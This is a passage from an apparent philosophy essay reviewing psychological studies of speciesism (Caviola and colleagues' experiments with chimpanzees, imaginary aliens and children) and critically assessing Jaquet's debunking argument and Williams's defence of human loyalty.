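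People who scored high tended to score high again four weeks later. They also tended to score higher on measures of racism, sexism, homophobia and social dominance orientation, which is roughly the belief that some groups should dominate others. Caviola's summary of the research in *The Psychology of Speciesism* adds that higher scorers were more likely to help dogs than pigs, and more inclined to take a meat snack than a vegetarian one.

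The scale measures *species* preference less directly than its name suggests. A follower of Kant who thinks only rational beings have rights might agree that people may trade animals like possessions, but he would refuse to trade a rational alien. The correlation with racism means only that people who discount animals more than average tend to be more prejudiced than average. Most people could still prefer humans and detest racism.

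One of the team's questions separates species from capacity better. They asked whether people would rather help a chimpanzee or a human with a severe mental disability. According to Caviola, people were much more willing to help the human, even if they believed the chimpanzee was more intelligent and could suffer more. So beliefs about capacity don't fully explain the preference. But someone might choose the human because she belongs to a rational species, because she could have been a person, or simply because she is human, and the answers don't show which of these reasons people had.

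### Chimpanzees and aliens with minds like ours

In *Humans first* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues tried to separate these reasons. They recruited 2,217 Americans online for six studies and excluded those who failed checks of attention or understanding, which left 1,919.

In the first study, 250 participants read about mentally impaired humans and about chimpanzees who solve puzzles for scientists. The researchers stipulated that a human and a chimpanzee at the same mental level had the same capacities, and that all of them could suffer equally. A human and a chimpanzee then caught a lethal disease, and there was medicine for only one. When both had some language, some self-awareness and a basic sense of right and wrong, 78 per cent of participants favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had these abilities and the human lacked them, 66 per cent still favoured the human and 14 per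 cent favoured the chimpanzee.

The second study, with 253 participants, involved hypothetical chimpanzees that scientists had enhanced to a human level or beyond, much like McMahan's superchimp. Averaged over several choices, 70 per cent favoured the human when the two were equally able, 27 per cent thought it equally right to save either, and 3 per cent favoured the chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee was more able, the preference for humans weakened but remained, with 53 per cent favouring the human and 29 per cent the chimpanzee.

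Ability made less difference when the choice was between humans. When participants chose which of two chimpanzees of unequal ability to save, 62 per cent favoured the abler one. When the choice was between two humans, 51 per cent did, and almost all the others thought it equally right to save either. Many people apparently rank animals by ability but are more reluctant to rank humans that way.

A third study of 559 people replaced the chimpanzees with "Atlans", an imaginary alien species. Some participants learned that typical Atlans have minds like ours, though a few have severe disabilities. Others learned that typical Atlans have minds like monkeys', though a few are much more advanced. If people judged individuals by the norm of their species, as Cohen and Finnis recommend, they should have treated Atlans better in the first version. Averaged over four choices between a human and an Atlan,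 55 per cent favoured the humans in the first version and 60 per cent in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The result also fits poorly with the view that most people are modal personists. A disabled Atlan from a rational species could presumably have been a person, while an ordinary Atlan from a simple-minded species could not. If most participants were modal personists, they should have been more willing to pass over the second kind of Atlan to save a disabled human. Their answers differed by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, in the direction Kagan would predict, but the difference was again too small to distinguish from chance.

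These studies control for mental capacity but not for everything the burning building case holds fixed. Participants might have assumed that the human had more years to live than the chimpanzee, or more relatives who would grieve. They might also have found it hard to believe in a chimpanzee with a human mind. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer online questions in ways they think others would approve of, and might act differently if they met such beings.

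### Changing the rescuer

People may prefer the human in these cases because they believe humans have higher status or because they are loyal to their own kind. To find out which, Caviola and colleagues varied the rescuer's species. They told 214 participants about three species with equally advanced minds: humans, Atlans and a second alien species called Bredlans. They then asked what a human or an Atlan rescuer ought to do. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each answer.

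| Rescuer | Strangers in need | Save the first | Toss a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human, Atlan | 55.8 | 43.2 | 1.0 |
| Atlan | Human, Atlan | 13.6 | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| Human | Human, Bredlan | 48.1 | 50.9 | 1.0 |
| Atlan | Human, Bredlan | 18.2 | 71.8 | 10.0 |
| Human | Atlan, Bredlan | 2.9 | 95.2 | 1.9 |
| Atlan | Atlan, Bredlan | 45.5 | 48.2 | 6.3 |

Participants in one study advised a rescuer who had to choose between saving a human and saving a Bredlan, both strangers. When the rescuer was an Atlan, a member of a third species with no loyalty to either stranger, nearly three-quarters of participants told her to toss a coin. When the rescuer was human, about half told her to save the human. Since only the rescuer had changed, most of the preference for humans in this study seems to come from loyalty rather than from a belief that humans matter more to everyone.

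Caviola and colleagues also see evidence that a minority hold the second belief, that humans have greater value in an absolute sense. Eighteen per cent of participants said the Atlan should save the human, and 10 per cent said the Bredlan should. Participants were also more willing to let humans favour humans than to let Atlans favour Atlans. The researchers had expected religious people to be more likely to hold this belief, but found no such connection.

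Participants had to say whether the rescuer *should* save one stranger or toss a coin. A participant who thought that a human may save her fellow human, but needn't, had no obvious way to say so. We therefore can't tell from the figures how many people regard species loyalty as a duty and how many regard it as merely permissible.

The pattern was weaker with real animals. In one study, 394 people considered a scenario in which a human or a chimpanzee could take food either to trapped humans or to trapped chimpanzees of similar ability. When participants had to pick one group, 79 per cent said the human should feed the humans, and 60 per cent said the chimpanzee should feed the chimpanzees.

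A final study asked 249 people about harm as well as help. Here typical Atlans had only basic minds, like monkeys. Of those asked whom to help, 63 per cent put a human ahead of an Atlan of equal ability, and 82 per cent put a human ahead of a monkey. Of those asked about harm, 35 per cent would harm the Atlan to help the human, and 57 per cent would harm the monkey. This fits the common view that we have more freedom to be partial when helping than when harming. But the two questions weren't quite parallel, since the people asked about harm could avoid it by doing nothing.

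Participants thought Atlans and monkeys were about equally human-like and gave them similar scores for mental capacity, yet they treated the monkeys worse. People may be biased specifically against anything they think of as an animal. Caviola and colleagues call this explanation exploratory, and note that people may just find clever monkeys harder to imagine than clever aliens. If the bias is real, people would treat a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence worse than an alien with the same mind.

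### Children

In two studies with 622 participants in total, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving different numbers of humans and different numbers of dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs less, but most would still save ten pigs over one human.

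Wilks and colleagues concluded that the belief that humans matter far more than other animals appears late, and that people probably acquire it from their society. This doesn't discredit the belief, since children also learn late that the Earth goes round the Sun. Some of what they learn about humans and dogs may be morally relevant, such as how much longer people live and how much more they plan. But the finding makes it harder to say that a strong preference for humans is simply part of our nature, as Midgley suggested and as Setiya's humanism may require.

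### How bad people think extinction is

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess on 2,507 people from the British and American public and from among British students. In the basic version, participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Most thought extinction should be prevented, but in the British public sample only about a quarter gave Parfit's answer, that the difference between the second and third was greater.

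The answers changed a good deal with the case. Nearly half gave Parfit's answer when the victims were zebras, and also when the catastrophe left people infertile instead of killing them. Reminding participants of the long-term consequences also raised the figure. When the researchers added that the survivors' descendants would live in a utopia, about three-quarters agreed with Parfit.

The most likely explanation is that the deaths crowd out other thoughts. It seems callous to dwell on unwritten symphonies when billions of people have just died horribly. The infertile world removes most of the deaths and is much closer to the quiet ending, so it is a better test of whether people value humanity's survival for reasons other than the harm to victims. But the question is only whether extinction is *uniquely* bad, so someone could think the end of humanity is a terrible loss and still think the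 first 80 per cent of the damage is worse.

We also can't tell from the answers what people would miss. The utopia might appeal to them because it contains more happy lives or great achievements, or because it is ours. We could learn more by asking the same people to rank Continuation, Heirs, Strangers and Silence. If they thought Strangers nearly as bad as Silence, we would have some evidence that they value humanity for its own sake.

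### Are most people speciesists?

Some philosophers deny that most people are speciesists, though these results may seem to make it obvious. In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, Jaquet (2025) sets out their arguments in order to answer them.

Kagan argues that a speciesist must believe human interests count for more than the similar interests of *all* non-humans, and that hardly anyone believes this about Superman or E.T., the alien in Spielberg's film. Jaquet replies by describing Barb, a white woman who is rude to black people but thinks Asians and Latinos matter as much as she does. Barb is plainly a racist, although she doesn't look down on everyone who isn't white. Similarly, a person who discounts the interests of pigs can be a speciesist even if she treats aliens as equals.

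Jaquet also denies that people treat aliens as equals, pointing to the participants who preferred humans to Atlans. The figures he cites are averages over choices in which the two individuals often had different abilities, but the study with three equally advanced species also supports him. More than half of its participants thought a human should save the human rather than the Atlan.

However, Kagan asked whether E.T.'s suffering matters less, whereas loyalty alone could decide whom we would save if we couldn't save both a human and E.T. The experiments are evidence against his claim that most people aren't speciesists even in the sense of giving extra weight to their own kind. But he seems to be mostly right that people don't think humans have a higher status than other sophonts that everyone must respect, since most participants told the rescuer from a third species to toss a coin.

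Travis Timmerman argued in 2018 that people who call themselves speciesists would change their minds if they saw what their view implies. He imagined two individuals:

- **Anomaly** has human parents and looks like any other baby. A huge mutation means that she could never have children with a human, and her mind will never develop beyond a dog's.
- **Irene** is a human with an equally severe disability. A malicious scientist gives her a drug that makes her look exactly like a dog but leaves her human genes alone.

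Anomaly isn't human if genes determine species, and Irene isn't human if observable features do, but nobody wants to say that either matters less than other people. Timmerman infers that supposed speciesists never really believed their principle, since they would give it up on seeing this.

Jaquet thinks people would be more likely to insist that both are human and that the biologists' definitions don't capture the word's ordinary meaning. He also rejects the inference. Someone who thinks it wrong to eat any animal may decide that eating oysters is fine after learning that they feel nothing. We would normally say that this person had changed their mind, not that they had never held the first belief.

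Both replies are convincing, but the first has a consequence that Jaquet doesn't discuss. If people call Anomaly human because she was born into a human family and looks like us, they are using the everyday concept that Grau and Diamond describe, not the concept of a biological species. So some of what psychologists record as speciesism may be attachment to those who seem to share our life. The Atlans in the experiments were strangers from another world, and people might have answered differently if one of them had grown up among humans.

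The Belgian philosopher Stijn Bruers has suggested that we use species as a rough guide to mental capacity, much as an airline uses age as a rough guide to a pilot's eyesight. Bruers didn't deny that people are speciesists, but someone else could use his suggestion to deny it. Jaquet asks us to imagine glasses that show a bright aura around nearly every being with self-awareness and reason, and around hardly anything else. If we cared only about those capacities, we would start using the glasses and treat humans without an aura as badly as we now treat pigs, but almost nobody would do that. The experiments also suggest that people care about species itself, because the researchers told participants each individual's capacities, so participants didn't need species as a guide.

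Most people, then, discriminate by species, and they discriminate strongly against animals. That makes them speciesists in the sense Jaquet prefers, but it doesn't mean they accept the principle that humans outrank every other kind of being.

### Jaquet's debunking argument

Critics of speciesism can accept that the preference for humans is widespread and turn this to their advantage by explaining where it comes from. Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, gives an argument of this kind, directed at the belief that humans matter more than other animals:

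1. The main evidence for this belief is that it seems true to most people.
2. It seems true to them largely because of tribalism, our evolved tendency to favour members of our own group over outsiders.
3. Tribalism is an unreliable source of moral beliefs.
4. So the fact that the belief seems true is poor evidence for it.

He draws an analogy with a woman called Pam, who comes home and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table. She then remembers eating mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. This doesn't prove that there is no kangaroo, but she no longer has a good reason to think there is one.

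In support of the second premise, Jaquet points out that people form groups on almost any basis. In a 1973 experiment, participants who were explicitly divided into two groups at random still favoured their own group when sharing out money. We also draw a very sharp line between humans and animals, and tend to deny animals complex feelings, just as people often deny them to foreigners. In another experiment, British participants matched French names with animal words more often than they did English names.

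He gives two reasons for the third premise. Evolution favoured tribalism because it helped our ancestors cooperate and spread their genes, whether or not it gave them true moral beliefs. Tribalism also has a terrible record, since it seems to underlie racism and much other prejudice.

Jaquet thinks the argument removes the support for the belief favoring speciesism but doesn't directly show that the belief is false. Some opposing intuitions remain, such as that merely biological differences are irrelevant and that we shouldn't treat peaceful, intelligent aliens as we treat animals. Since the intuition favoring speciesism no longer counts against these, he provisionally concludes that speciesism is wrong.

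The second premise is less secure than he suggests. The matching experiment shows that people associate foreigners with animals, which isn't the same as thinking of animals as a kind of foreign tribe. Participants also treated Atlans better than monkeys, although both are outsiders and participants found them equally human-like. If tribalism were the whole explanation, we would expect them to treat Atlans at least as badly. Nor does tribalism easily explain why children put humans first much less than adults do, since Jaquet cites evidence that even infants prefer their own group. Perhaps children have the tribal tendency but must learn that humans are the relevant tribe.

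Jaquet thinks a second bad influence is at work as well. People who love animals but eat them feel uncomfortable, and reduce the discomfort by deciding that animals don't matter much. He suggests a way to combine the two influences. If *C*₁ is our confidence that humans matter more, *C*₂ is the part that comes from this discomfort and *C*₃ is the part that comes from tribalism, then our justified confidence is at most

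*C*₁ − (*C*₂ + *C*₃).

If *C*₁ is 0.9 and *C*₂ and *C*₃ are both 0.4, our confidence that humans matter more can be at most 0.1 under the formula, so we should be at least 90 per cent sure that they don't. But removing bad evidence for a claim shouldn't by itself make us nearly certain that the claim is false. Pam can go back to thinking a kangaroo very unlikely only because she already knew that kangaroos seldom break into houses. We have no such background probability in ethics, so a better response would be to stop relying on the intuition and see what the other arguments support.

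### Loyalties with the same origin

One reply to Jaquet is that loyalties we are right to keep may have a similar origin. Parents' special concern for their children also evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. If such an origin is enough to discredit a belief, we should also distrust our belief that we owe our own children more than strangers.

Jaquet answers that concern for relatives and friends comes from different psychological mechanisms than tribalism, which serves to bind large groups of people who don't know one another. He adds that evolution also shaped the mechanisms behind concern for relatives and friends, so beliefs in special duties to family may be unjustified too. Most people will find this much harder to believe than any conclusion it could support. He would do better to rely on tribalism's bad record, which parental love doesn't share.

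But the tendency to care about unknown members of one's own group may also make people more willing to pay taxes for strangers' hospitals. It may even support opposition to racism, when people come to see all humans as one group. And if we believe that a severely disabled woman is our equal because we think of her as "one of us", an argument that discredits the belief that humans matter more than animals may also weaken our confidence in her equality. Jaquet could reply that we should protect her because she can suffer, and give animals the same consideration. That is consistent, but many people who dislike speciesism would still want to say that killing her is worse than killing a pig.

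### Does the argument undermine too much?

Evolution may have shaped our whole capacity for moral judgement, which also produces plenty of false beliefs. If so, the argument would count against every moral belief, including the belief that speciesism is wrong. Jaquet answers with a suggestion from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Our ancestors gained nothing from seeing the stars, but they could see them because they had eyes for other purposes. Similarly, evolution may have given us a general power of reasoning that also lets us discover moral truths. Tribalism isn't such a general power, so we have more reason to distrust it.

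This is a reasonable answer, though a defender of humanity's special importance can claim to have used the same power of reasoning. Whether he did depends on how much of his belief comes from tribalism, which we can't tell from the evidence.

The opposing intuitions may also have origins that cast doubt on them. Caviola and colleagues speculate that people let aliens favour their own kind partly because doing so signals fairness, which encourages others to cooperate with them. Signalling fairness to creatures who can't understand the signal brings no advantage, so we make less effort to appear fair to pigs. If this is right, evolution also favoured our feeling that we must treat intelligent aliens decently because it was useful, yet Jaquet needs that feeling to be trustworthy. He could still rely on the principle that merely biological differences don't matter, but then his conclusion would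 rest mostly on that principle, and the debunking argument would add little.

Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, doubt that experiments can settle large questions in ethical theory. That seems right. Experiments can show that a belief varies with something, such as the rescuer's species, but we need a moral argument to show that it shouldn't. For example, Caviola and colleagues say that regarding humans as more important to everyone just because they are human "clearly seems like a bias". Their data show that some people regard humans this way, but calling it a bias assumes that being human isn't a good reason to do so.

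### Williams and the origins of loyalty

The debunking argument assumes that the preference for humans is a belief about how much humans matter, and that people offer their intuition as evidence for it. Some people do, but Williams claimed only that humans matter more *to us*. He wasn't using intuition as evidence of an independent fact, so showing that intuition is unreliable doesn't count against his claim. Similarly, a woman who learns that hormones helped her bond with her baby hasn't found a flaw in her evidence, because her love was never based on evidence.

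Origins may still matter to Williams's defence. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he argued that the story of how we came to value something can strengthen or weaken our commitment to it. So we can ask whether people's loyalty to humanity would survive an accurate account of how it arose. It might be more likely to survive than most racist loyalties, because someone can be loyal to humanity without believing anything false about aliens. But she might trust her preference for humans less if she noticed that it was strongest when she knew least about the alien.

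The experiments fit Williams's view better than the view that humans have a higher status, since many participants accepted that Atlans may put Atlans first. But they also show a limit to his defence, because about 43 per cent of participants thought a human choosing between a human and an Atlan should toss a coin. If our reasons depend on what we already care about, as Williams believed, some of these people may have no reason to favour the human, and he could not tell them they had overlooked one.
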